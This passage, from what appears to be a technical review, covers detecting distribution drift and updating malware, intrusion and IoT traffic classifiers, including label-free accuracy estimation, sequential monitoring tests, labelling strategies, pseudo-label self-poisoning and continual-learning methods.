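The score runs from 0 (no change) to 1, and KSWIN monitors it for sudden shifts. This method ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, but a new attack may be visible only in those features.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, and confidence often falls on unfamiliar data. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, but models are often overconfident on new kinds of data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works in three steps:

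1. Run the model on labelled validation data from the old distribution and record its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of validation examples with confidence below it equals that error rate.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled data. The share with confidence below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

For example, if the model gets 50 of 1,000 validation examples wrong, the threshold goes just above the 50th-lowest confidence score. If 120 of 1,000 new examples score below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

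ATC's estimate is correct when the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it, so the examples below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. Step 2 guarantees this equality on the validation data, but not on new data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard correction for overconfidence.

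| Image test | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but it did badly when a familiar class contained new subtypes, such as dog breeds absent from training. New malware families resemble this case, so an operator shouldn't expect errors as small as one or two points for them. Rare attacks are also a problem, because missing all of them would barely change accuracy.

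### Why unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even an operator who knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs can determine the accuracy of any given classifier only if this information leaves a single possibility for P(y given x) in the new data.

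If there is only one possibility, the operator can calculate the error. If there are two, A and B, they must disagree about how likely some inputs are to be malicious. A classifier has a higher error rate under A than under B if it labels inputs "benign" where they are more likely to be malicious under A than under B, and "malicious" where they are less likely to be. But A and B produce the same unlabelled inputs, so any method must give the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one.

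For example, a detector might mark every large upload as malicious on a network that carries 1,000 flows a month. If large uploads rise from 180 to 340 a month, the operator can see the rise but does not know which flows are malicious.

| | Large uploads (malicious) | Small uploads (malicious) | Detector's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training month | 180 (90) | 820 (10) | 100 |
| Later month, under covariate shift | 340 (170) | 660 (8) | 178 |
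| Later month, under prior probability shift | 340 (270) | 660 (30) | 100 |

Under covariate shift, half of all large uploads are still malicious, so more large uploads mean more false alarms, and the error rate rises from 10% to 17.8%. Under prior probability shift, attacks have tripled but the share of large uploads within each class is unchanged, so the error rate stays at 10%. Without any assumption about the shift, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

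Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shift. An operator who assumes covariate shift can estimate the new error by weighting each old example by P_new(x)/P_old(x), if the old data cover the new inputs. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects change without labels by assuming prior probability shift, also called label shift. These assumptions can be reasonable for a new camera or a change in staffing, but attackers may change their behavior in ways that violate them.

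### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look at the data. An operator who computes a new one every day and raises an alarm whenever it excludes the acceptable error rate will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed to hold simultaneously at all times.

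Their test compares two bounds. U is an upper bound on the model's average error before deployment, and L_t is a lower bound on its average error from deployment up to time t. The operator also sets a tolerance, ε, for how much extra error is acceptable. The test raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. This holds for any type of shift, and the test ignores harmless changes.

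The average covers the whole period since deployment, so good early performance can hide later harm. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 100 days and then 10%, and the limit is 8%. The running average takes another 150 days to pass the limit, even without allowing for sampling error. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses this by computing one confidence sequence forwards from the start and another backwards from the present, and declaring a change when the two no longer overlap. The expected detection delay is shorter when the shift is more harmful.

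Both tests need labels for the errors they track. Labelling a random sample is enough to monitor false alarms, but if only 100 in 10 million flows are malicious, a random sample of 10,000 would usually contain no attacks. Analysts' verdicts on alarms don't cover missed attacks either, so measuring recall requires labels from another source, such as later incident reports or planned test attacks. The standard guarantee also assumes independent examples, but one attack can generate thousands of nearly identical flows.

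Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error from the input. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off above which this second model flags an input as a likely error. In use, they calculate

L_t = share of new inputs flagged − share of old data flagged wrongly − margin for sampling error

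Suppose the second model flagged 10% of the old data, including 1% wrongly, and now flags 18% of new inputs. Subtracting the 1% and a margin of 1.5 points, at least 15.5% of new inputs should be real errors that it has flagged, up from 9%, so the test raises an alarm. This estimate is valid only if wrong flags have not become more common. If the extra flags came from a new backup service that the detector classified correctly, the alarm would be false and the guarantee would not apply. The test can also miss an attack if the attackers imitate ordinary traffic so well that the second model flags no additional inputs.

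In tests with artificial shifts, this method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On American census data, with models trained in one state and tested in others over five years, it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. Even so, the lack of an alarm from such a detector is weak evidence that a model is still working.

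More recent methods combine predictions with some labels or try to diagnose the type of shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large set of estimated errors with a small labelled sample, and controls false alarms over time. For example, suppose the estimated error rate is 4% over 100,000 flows. On 500 randomly chosen flows that analysts have labelled, the estimate is 4.5% but the true rate is 7%. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 6.5%. The sample must be recent, or the correction will be out of date.

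*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes weighted conformal test martingales, a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues. A test martingale works like a gambler's winnings from bets that the data have changed. Large winnings are evidence of change because they are unlikely if the data have stayed the same. The weighted version adapts to mild covariate shift so that it reacts mainly to harmful changes, which it then diagnoses as concept shift or extreme covariate shift.

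### Retraining on an alarm or on a calendar

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, tested whether alarms could reduce retraining. They divided 23,380 samples from five Android malware families into batches of 50, in date order, and grouped similar samples in each pair of neighbouring batches into clusters. They then calculated each sample's silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other samples in its cluster and b is its average distance to the samples in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and well separated. A change of more than 0.05 in the average score triggered retraining.

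Retraining on every batch required 423 models, while retraining only after an alarm required 256, or 39% fewer. The average accuracy of alarm-triggered retraining was within 1% of that of retraining on every batch, which served as the upper reference. The reduction in models ranged from 31% to 49%, depending on the family.

A follow-up, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared three triggers on 20 pairs of families. One trigger used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a reference batch. It tracked the ratio of new samples outside the boundary to those inside. These are the results for a small neural network.

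| When the model is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | all |
| Every batch | 0.967 | none |
| Alarm from clustering | 0.948 | about 58% |
| Alarm from one-class support vector machine | 0.949 | about 65% |
| Alarm from MMD | 0.938 | about 69% |

These figures are probably optimistic for a deployed detector. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data and chose the triggers' settings after seeing the results. Each batch contained a single malware family, so someone had to identify each sample's family before the trigger could run. The classifiers also only had to tell two families apart.

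Neither study reports how accurate the models would be if they were retrained on every second batch, which would avoid about half of the retraining without any detector. The results show that retraining on every batch is unnecessary, but they don't show that retraining after alarms works better than retraining on a less frequent fixed schedule.

A drift detector that uses no labels can reduce labeling further. With one adaptive classifier, Drago and colleagues' trigger used 5.4% of the labels and reached an accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.989 for a version that used every label, so it made about three times as many errors. They created the drift by interleaving two parts of NSL-KDD, which made the change sudden and so easier to detect than a gradual one.

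Alarms are most useful when long stable periods end in sudden breaks, as on the Czech network. When change is steady, retraining on a fixed schedule is better, because a detector that raises an alarm in most periods avoids little retraining. In Mishra and Stamp's study, for example, one family needed 48 models for 70 batches. A fixed schedule also makes sense when retraining takes few resources, when labels arrive regularly, or when each period has too little data for a reliable test. It is safer against attacks that imitate normal traffic, since these may never trigger an input-based alarm, but it helps only if the labels used for retraining include those attacks.

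Most operators can combine alarms with the maximum interval taken from the decay curve. Because a change in inputs may be harmless, engineers should first respond to an alarm by checking for broken equipment and labeling a sample of recent data. If the sample confirms a loss of performance, they can start work on an update, but the alarm is not evidence that the updated model will be better than the current one.

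## Choosing and checking the labels for an update

The recent labels that confirm a loss of performance can also be used to train the updated model. Most operators can't get enough of these labels, so they have to choose which examples people should label, and studies disagree about how to choose.

### Why labels are scarce

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store. An average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, which would be less than 1% of those submissions.

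Labels also arrive late. In *CITADEL*, a paper about the Android malware detector of the same name, Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) report that antivirus vendors may take weeks to agree on how to label a new variant. A model updated with last month's verdicts may therefore be trained partly on labels that the vendors later revise.

Antivirus engines disagree even about older files, and datasets differ in how many engines must flag an app for it to count as malware. TESSERACT and LAMDA required four detections. The newest version of Hypercube, another Android dataset, requires two and leaves out apps that exactly one engine flagged. An app with three detections is therefore labelled malware in Hypercube but is missing from LAMDA.

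This choice may greatly affect scores. Without updates, McFadden and colleagues' detector, DRMD, had an AUT of 0.61 on an earlier version of Hypercube, which required four engines and ended in 2023. In a later test on the two-engine version, which runs to the end of 2024, its average F1 was only 0.435, even with 400 new labels a month. The extra year probably explains part of the gap, but these two tests can't show how much.

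Language models can label files quickly, but when malware is rare, many of the files they label malicious may be harmless. *Trident* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was given logs of what 1,000 Windows files did when they ran. The model correctly labelled 96.2% of the malware but also labelled 8.8% of the harmless files malicious. In a set of 1,000 files containing 100 malware files, those rates would give about 96 correct malware labels and 79 wrong ones. Newer models may do better, but an operator would need to measure their false-alarm rate before training on their labels.

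### Ways to spend a labelling budget

In active learning, the model's scores determine which examples people label. The most common version is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples with the least certain predictions. Suppose a detector gives five apps malware probabilities of 0.02, 0.45, 0.58, 0.91 and 0.99, and an analyst has time to label two. Uncertainty sampling picks the apps at 0.45 and 0.58. The analyst would not check the app at 0.02, even if it were a new banking trojan that the detector had missed.

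Distance-based selection picks examples that are unlike the training data. CADE, a method from 2021, measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known class and divides that distance by the class's usual spread. This can find a new malware family even when the classifier is confident in its prediction. It misses malware that closely resembles harmless apps, and it selects some harmless apps for labelling only because they are unusual.

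Uniform sampling picks examples at random, so its labels represent the whole stream and give a fair estimate of the error rate. But like random samples for monitoring, it usually misses rare attacks.

Pseudo-labelling needs no analysts, because a model assigns the labels and training treats them as true. It can use the whole stream, but it provides no independent information about the examples the model gets wrong.

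DRMD, a malware detector, learns whether to label each app "harmless" or "malware" itself or refer it to an analyst, whose label it later trains on. During training, it receives a reward for each correct label and a penalty for each wrong one. If it refers an app it would have mislabelled, it receives a reward equal to a tenth of the penalty it avoided, minus a fixed amount. If it refers an app it would have labelled correctly, it receives a penalty of ten times the reward it gave up, plus the same fixed amount. These weights discourage the detector from referring every app.

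### Android detectors with up to 400 new labels a month

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested whether such scores find a detector's errors. Their evaluation framework, AURORA, measures whether a detector is less confident when it is wrong, and whether this remains true as malware changes.

The October 2026 version of the study uses 224,965 Hypercube apps, about one in ten of them malware. The researchers trained ten classifiers on fully labelled apps from 2021. Each month, a classifier classified the new apps, then received the true labels of a fixed number of them, chosen by its confidence score. It trained on these apps before the next month. The researchers also tested alternative confidence scores and four versions of Transcendent, a method that judges how typical an app is of its predicted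 class, for a total of sixteen configurations. They repeated each run five times and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

They measured the trend as the median of the slopes between every pair of months. F1 fell in every configuration and at every budget.

| Labels a month | Highest average F1 | Largest share of errors among the chosen apps | Share expected by chance | F1 points lost per month |
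|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.1 | 7.2% | 1.5% | 1.15–1.55 |
| 100 | 36.0 | 12.0% | 2.9% | 1.13–1.56 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 19.2% | 5.8% | 1.01–1.58 |
| 400 | 43.5 | 30.6% | 11.7% | 0.81–1.61 |

More labels raised F1 but did not stop the decline. At 400 labels a month, a steady loss at these rates would total 23 to 47 points over the period.

The 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of the month's errors, depending on the configuration. In a typical month, with 3,400 apps and an error rate of 8.1%, a detector would make about 275 errors. Choosing 400 apps at random would find about 32 of these errors. Choosing them by the best score would find about 84 and miss about 190.

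The detectors made some of the unseen errors with high confidence. DRMD's most confident 1% of predictions had an error rate of 13.0%, above its average. The error rate was 16.8% for the most confident 1% under CADE's distance score. That score is based on the assumption that errors lie far from the centre of a class, but on Hypercube many lay close to it.

AURORA summarises the quality of a ranking in one number. It sorts n predictions from most to least confident and averages the error rate over every possible cut-off:

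AURC = 1/n × the sum, for j from 1 to n, of (errors among the j most confident predictions) / j

It then subtracts the value for a perfect ranking, in which every error comes last. For example, if the second of four predictions is wrong, the error rates at the four cut-offs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.27. A perfect ranking would average 0.06, so the excess is 0.21. On Hypercube, DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin, the neural network from the earlier decay tests that uses DREBIN's inputs, had the lowest excess. A team that picks a detector by F1 alone may therefore get one that is worse at choosing what to label.

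These rankings also got worse over time in 13 of the 16 configurations. For one score, the probability of ranking an error as less certain than a correct answer fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers also tested withholding a detector's least certain verdicts. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have withheld verdicts on an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. F1 on the remaining apps fell in nine of the sixteen configurations. DeepDrebin's F1, for example, fell from 38.5 to 31.1.

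This can happen because many of the uncertain verdicts are correct detections. Suppose a detector finds 40 malicious apps, misses 60 and raises 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.42. If it withholds 20 correct detections and 20 false alarms, F1 on the remaining apps falls to 0.31, even though 20 errors are gone. Analysts who reviewed everything withheld would still catch the 20 malicious apps, so the lower F1 is not a reason to stop referring uncertain cases. But an operator shouldn't assume the remaining verdicts are more reliable.

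The decline did not appear on every dataset. When Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older datasets, F1 was almost flat on APIGraph, rose in most runs on AndroZoo, and changed by between −0.55 and +0.14 points a month on Transcendent. With 400 labels a month, the best F1 on these datasets was between 84.5 and 92.9. Hypercube has newer malware, and its harmless and malicious apps come from the same market and are dated by when they were published there. The training procedures also differed, so it's unclear which difference caused the decline. Even on the older data, the score could get worse while F1 was good. In one AndroZoo run with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its ability to rank its own errors fell below chance.

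All of these tests assumed that correct labels arrived immediately, so a real operator would probably do worse.

### Two years of traffic from household devices

*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that identifies a device from its encrypted traffic. Network operators use such classifiers to find devices with known security flaws. The dataset contains 3.8 million flow records from a laboratory that had been in use for over two years, with 21 types of device, including speakers, cameras and smart plugs.

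The researchers trained a random forest on traffic from the last three months of 2021. Its macro-F1 was 0.974 on a random split of those months, so this starting score is somewhat inflated. They then tested it week by week through 2022 and 2023. Without updates, average performance began to fall in mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. Device types differed widely: recall stayed high for six, declined for eleven, and fell and then recovered for four.

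When the researchers labelled all new traffic each week and retrained on everything collected so far, the decline almost disappeared. This took about 3.4 million labels, or 33,000 a week, far more than most operators could provide. Still, the result showed that missing labels were the main cause of the decline, and that the features and the type of model were good enough.

To reduce the cost, the researchers built a conformity detector, which checks whether a flow looks normal for the device that the classifier says it came from. It works in three steps:

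1. For each device type and each of 22 traffic features, estimate how common each value is in the labelled data.
2. Mark the rarest values as abnormal, up to a total probability of 1%.
3. Flag a new flow if any of its features has an abnormal value for the predicted device.

The detector also shows which features caused the flag. For example, when the classifier misclassified one camera as a speaker, the largest packet size and the size of the first packet with content were both abnormal.

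The detector flags a flow if any one of 22 features triggers it, so false flags are common. If the features were independent, it would flag about 20% of ordinary flows (1 − 0.99²²). Over the two years, it flagged 77% of misclassified flows but also about half of the correctly classified ones, because devices developed new behaviour that the classifier still handled well.

Azizi and colleagues first labelled only the flagged flows and updated the classifier and the conformity detector each week, which gave an average F1 of 0.917. When they instead used the detector only to decide how many flows to label and picked those flows at random, F1 rose to 0.965, close to the result of labelling everything.

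The Google Nest Mini speaker shows what went wrong with the flagged flows. In the week of 30 July 2022, its F1 score fell from 0.938 to 0.446. The next week, after retraining on the flagged flows, it was 0.389. The speaker had developed several new traffic patterns, and the flagged flows came from only some of them. The conformity detector then learned from the same narrow selection, so it kept missing the other patterns.

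This comparison makes random sampling look better than it was, because random sampling used labels for 10.15% of all flows, compared with 2.66%. The researchers also ran a fairer test with small budgets, but it compared random sampling with uncertainty sampling and left out the flagged flows.

| How the flows were chosen | Flows labelled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, fixed rate | 0.100% | 0.897 |
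| Lowest confidence | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| Lowest confidence within each predicted device type | 0.123% | 0.891 |
| At random, rate set by the conformity detector | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| At random, rate set by classifier confidence | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| At random, rate also random | 0.050% | 0.880 |

The classifier remained fairly accurate with a labeling budget of 0.1%, only about 33 flows a week. At this budget, random sampling beat uncertainty sampling by about one point.

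The researchers conclude that a drift detector should determine how much to label, not which examples. They set the rate with

labelling rate = maximum rate × (share of flows flagged this week / highest weekly share so far)

If the detector flags 30% of flows this week and the highest share so far is 40%, the operator labels at three quarters of the maximum rate. Setting the rate this way saved 17% of the labels and lowered F1 by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. But the researchers did not test a fixed rate of 0.083%, which would save as many labels. A straight line between the random-sampling results at 0.05% and 0.1% suggests that this fixed rate would score about 0.891, almost the same as the 0.893 for the detector's rate. The evidence against letting the detector choose the flows is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting it set the rate.

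### Whether the studies agree

Selecting samples by AURORA's scores found more errors than random selection would have, but random selection trained a better device classifier. These results are compatible because a batch with many errors isn't necessarily good training data. If most of the errors come from one new behaviour, the model learns that behaviour and little else. Herzog and colleagues did not train any detector on randomly chosen labels, so their results can't show whether uncertainty sampling was worth using.

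Two other sources compare the methods on malware. *Trident* reports that the creators of BODMAS, a Windows malware dataset, retrained a classifier every month on 1% of the previous month's files, and that choosing those files at random worked about as well as more complex methods. Haque and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction from the device study. The table shows CITADEL's F1 on three Android datasets. "Smallest margin" refers to the apps whose two class probabilities are closest.

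| Labels for updates | APIGraph | MaMaDroid features | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| 400 a month, at random | 79.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| 400 a month, smallest margin | 92.3 | 42.7 | 75.7 |

Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. A device with new firmware sends thousands of similar flows, so a small random sample will probably include some. Malware is more fragmented. LAMDA has 1,380 families, and many of its malicious apps share a family with no other app, so a random sample is less likely to include each new kind.

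But this can't fully explain the MaMaDroid result. That dataset has about 10,000 apps a year, so 400 labels a month cover nearly half of them. A random half should represent the new apps well, yet F1 was only 1.6 points higher than with no updates. Part of CITADEL's training may have worked badly with randomly chosen apps, so other detectors may not show such a large gap.

Given this evidence, a sensible operator would split the labeling budget between the two methods and compare them on its own data. With 400 labels a month, for example, 300 could go to apps the model is uncertain about and 100 to random ones. Herzog and colleagues point out that labels chosen by uncertainty are not representative enough to estimate F1, so the random labels are worth having even if they train the model less well. A random sample of 100 gives a rough estimate of the overall error rate, with a standard error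 of 2.7 percentage points when the true rate is 8%.

### CITADEL, and a detector that called everything malware

CITADEL combines a few human labels with many pseudo-labels. It represents an app as a list of zeros and ones, each showing whether the app has a certain property, such as a permission. For each unlabelled app, training works as follows:

1. Randomly flip 1% of the values and classify the result.
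2. If the model is at least 95% confident, keep its answer as a pseudo-label.
3. Flip 5% of the original values and train the model to give the same answer.

The flips imitate small changes between malware versions and discourage the model from relying on any single property. Every month, CITADEL also asks analysts to label the apps with the highest score:

score = (1 − margin) + distance to the nearest labelled app + (1 − confidence)

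The program first rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. With only two classes, margin and confidence contain the same information, although the researchers describe the three criteria as complementary. If the confidence is p, the margin is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The two are identical after rescaling, so the score counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

With 400 labels a month, CITADEL's average F1 on LAMDA was 77.7, and with 50 it was still 70.9. The main rival, an active-learning detector that Chen, Ding and Wagner published in 2023, reached 43.0 with 400 labels. On APIGraph, which covers a shorter period, the two were almost equal, with CITADEL at 93.5 and the rival at 92.4.

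The rival's yearly results on LAMDA show a failure that its average F1 hides.

| Year | Apps tested | Rival: false alarms | Rival: missed malware | CITADEL: false alarms | CITADEL: missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21,839 | 8,646 | 1,324 | 1,458 | 1,796 |
| 2017 | 19,829 | 15,557 | 0 | 354 | 525 |
| 2020 | 20,415 | 11,144 | 0 | 161 | 967 |
| 2024 | 9,686 | 9,527 | 0 | 42 | 57 |

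From 2017 onwards, the rival called every app malware, although it received new, correct labels every month. It missed no malware, and its false alarms match the number of harmless apps in the test. An operator who tracked only recall would have seen a perfect score. F1 would not have made the problem obvious either, because about 45% of the apps tested in 2020 were malware, so a program that flagged everything that year would have an F1 of 0.62. Counting the alarms would have revealed the failure immediately.

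Haque and colleagues attribute the failure to the detector's inability to follow the changing boundary between malware and harmless apps, but they don't trace it to a specific step in the updates. The design does not always fail this way. An adapted version that Herzog and colleagues tested on Hypercube had an average F1 of 39.1, compared with about 18 for flagging everything.

### How pseudo-labels teach a model its own errors

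Suppose 40 apps from a new malware family arrive in a month, and the detector classifies them as harmless with 97% confidence. They pass CITADEL's 95% threshold, so the next update trains the detector to label them harmless. This raises its confidence that the family is harmless, and next month's members pass the threshold even more easily. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker.

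A confidence threshold removes errors that the model is unsure about but keeps the confident ones. AURORA's results show that confident errors can be common. DRMD's most confident predictions were wrong more often than its predictions overall. A high threshold can still help, as Haque and colleagues found that lowering it below 95% made CITADEL worse.

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) adds a second filter. It updates a Windows malware classifier without new human labels. The system first turns each file's bytes into a small greyscale image and trains a model on old labelled images and new unlabelled ones, so that the model learns features common to both. This model assigns the pseudo-labels. The system then discards files that the model labelled with low confidence and files that look unlike others with the same pseudo-label. Finally, it trains a separate classifier on the remaining files,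 using a map of how each program's instructions connect. Because the two models use different information about a file, the second may avoid repeating the first one's mistakes.

On monthly collections of Windows malware from 2024, LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6% over no update and came within 4% of a model given all the true labels. It did about as well as an earlier method that used 300 human labels. The filters kept just over half of the new files and raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by 14% on average.

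The method did poorly on a dataset where some classes had few examples, and it worked best with at least 244 new files per class. This is a serious limit for security, because a new attack usually begins with a few files. The filters may also discard the most unfamiliar files, which matter most for an update.

When researchers flipped labels at random, CITADEL's F1 on APIGraph fell only from 93.5 to 91.3 with 10% of labels wrong and to 87.8 with 20% wrong. This test may understate the harm from self-poisoning, because random errors partly cancel out during training, while self-poisoning puts the same wrong label on a whole family. F1 was still 70.0 with 90% of labels flipped. A two-class model that learned mainly from such labels would get most answers backwards, so the flips probably did not affect all of CITADEL's training data.

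Operators can limit the damage by discarding old pseudo-labels before each update and assigning new ones, so that mistakes do not become permanent. They should also have people check separate random samples of the "harmless" and "malware" pseudo-labels. If 5% of the stream is malware and the model labels a fifth of that malware as harmless, only about 1% of its "harmless" labels are wrong, so the sample has to be large enough to detect a small error rate.

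### Keeping contaminated data out of an update

Contaminated data can also come from outside the model. Antivirus engines sometimes copy each other's mistakes, so several matching verdicts may reflect a single error. A recording of "normal" traffic may include an unnoticed intrusion. Attackers also control some of the incoming data. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target both pseudo-labelling and active learning to move a detector's decision boundary gradually. The researchers suggest that CITADEL's selection method reduces this risk but leave stronger protection to future work.

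The first defence is to control where training data come from. An operator can record the source, date and labelling method of every example, give more weight to sources with verified labels, and limit how much any one source contributes to an update. If a source later turns out to be bad, the source records let the operator remove its examples and retrain. However, a trusted source can be wrong, and a strict limit may exclude the first examples of a new attack.

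Label audits catch some of the remaining errors. A second analyst labels a random sample without seeing the original labels, and the team investigates any disagreements. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. A sample drawn from the whole dataset can still miss errors that affect one small family, so it makes sense to check new families and sudden changes in the class balance separately. For malware, the operator should look up antivirus verdicts again after some weeks, since many early ones will have changed.

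The third defence is a clean reserved set: carefully checked examples that never enter training. *Trident* shows how such a set can help check a machine's output. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules for recognising malware, and the researchers tested them on 7,006 harmless files. One rule, which treated changes to internet proxy settings as a sign of malware, matched 158 of the harmless files. The researchers discarded every rule that flagged any harmless file or failed to run properly, and kept 8,648.

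An operator can use a reserved set in the same way to test an updated detector before release. If the new model starts flagging many of the harmless examples or missing known attacks, something may be wrong with the new data. The set should include randomly chosen recent examples as well as older attacks, because a set of only uncertain cases would misstate the error rate. It needs new examples regularly, and analysts should keep access to it separate from the system that collects training data, so that one compromised source cannot affect both. Even then, the test will miss damage that affects only inputs unlike any in the set.

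## Updating intrusion and malware detectors without losing old attacks

Once the labels are ready, the operator has to train the existing detector on them, and plain fine-tuning can destroy much of its existing ability. Continual-learning methods limit this damage either by training on something that stands in for the old data or by restricting how much the weights can change. In most tests on security data, storing some real old examples works best.

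### How the main methods work

Replay stores a sample of old examples in a memory buffer and mixes them into each update, so the error that training reduces is

L = L_new + L_buffer

Fine-tuning on new data alone doesn't compute a gradient on the old data. The old examples in the buffer provide an estimate of that gradient, so training can correct a step that would make the detector miss an old attack.

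Many replay methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full, with M examples, the program adds the nth example it sees with probability M/n and removes a random stored one to make room. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, but the buffer may hold no examples of a rare attack. A class-balanced buffer solves this by reserving places for each kind of attack.

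Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most for the old data:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × the sum, over all weights i, of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is a weight's current value, θ*_i is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i comes from the Fisher information and is the average, over old examples, of the squared gradient of log p(y given x) with respect to that weight. If λ is 1 and two weights both move by 0.2, a weight with F = 10 adds 0.2 to the loss and a weight with F = 0.1 adds 0.002, so training can change the second weight to fit the new attack with little penalty. The penalty is an approximation that holds near the old weights, so it becomes less reliable when an update has to move them far.

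Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but calculates importance during training. At each step, it multiplies a weight's gradient by the distance the weight moved and adds up the results with the sign reversed. This total, ω_i, estimates how much of the fall in error came from that weight. After each domain (a set of data with its own distribution, such as one type of attack), SI adds

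ω_i / (D_i² + ξ)

to the weight's importance, where D_i is how far the weight moved in total and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps a copy of the old model and runs it on the new examples. The updated model has to learn the new labels while giving probabilities close to the old model's:

L = L_new + α × KL(old probabilities ‖ new probabilities)

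KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets its weight. The comparison uses only new inputs, so it does little to preserve detection of old attacks that look nothing like them.

Generative replay trains a second model to imitate the old data, and the detector trains on these imitations instead of stored examples. *MalCL* (2025) applies this method to malware and recommends it when access to old data is limited. If the imitations are poor, the detector trains on noisy data.

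| Method | What the operator stores | Extra work in each update |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples and their labels | Training on the stored examples |
| EWC | Old weights and one importance value per weight | Calculating gradients on a sample of each domain |
| SI | Old weights and one importance value per weight | A small calculation at every training step |
| LwF | A copy of the old model | Running the old model on the new examples |
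| Generative replay | A generator, often with a copy of the old model | Training the generator and producing examples |

### Measuring what a model keeps and what it learns

Suppose a detector learns T domains one after another, and R(i, j) is its score on domain j after training on domain i. Three measures describe the outcome:

- Average performance is the mean of R(T, j) over all domains.
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all domains except the last. A negative value means forgetting.
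- Plasticity is the mean of R(j, j) − R(j − 1, j) over all domains except the first, or how much each update improved the score on its own domain.

| Domain | Just before training on it | When learned | At the end | Change since learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 | – |

In this example, average performance is 0.83, backward transfer is (−0.25 − 0.07)/2 = −0.16, and plasticity is (0.32 + 0.24)/2 = 0.28. The average of −0.16 does not show the 25-point loss on the first domain, so an operator also needs the separate rows.

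Another measure, mean stability, is the average of the backward transfer calculated after each update. If the score on domain 1 was 0.85 after the second update, backward transfer at that point was −0.10, and mean stability over the two updates is −0.13.

### Forty-eight simulated attack domains

Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared all five methods with plain fine-tuning. The researchers, from Uppsala University and Ericsson, simulated networks of small, low-power devices that pass messages to one another until they reach a central node. They used four attacks on the way these devices choose routes:

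- In a blackhole attack, a malicious node attracts traffic by advertising a false position in the network, then drops it.
- In a flooding attack, the attacker keeps sending a message that other nodes have to answer.
- In a worst-parent attack, a compromised node leads its neighbours to choose poor routes.
- In a local-repair attack, the attacker repeatedly triggers repairs that the network does not need.

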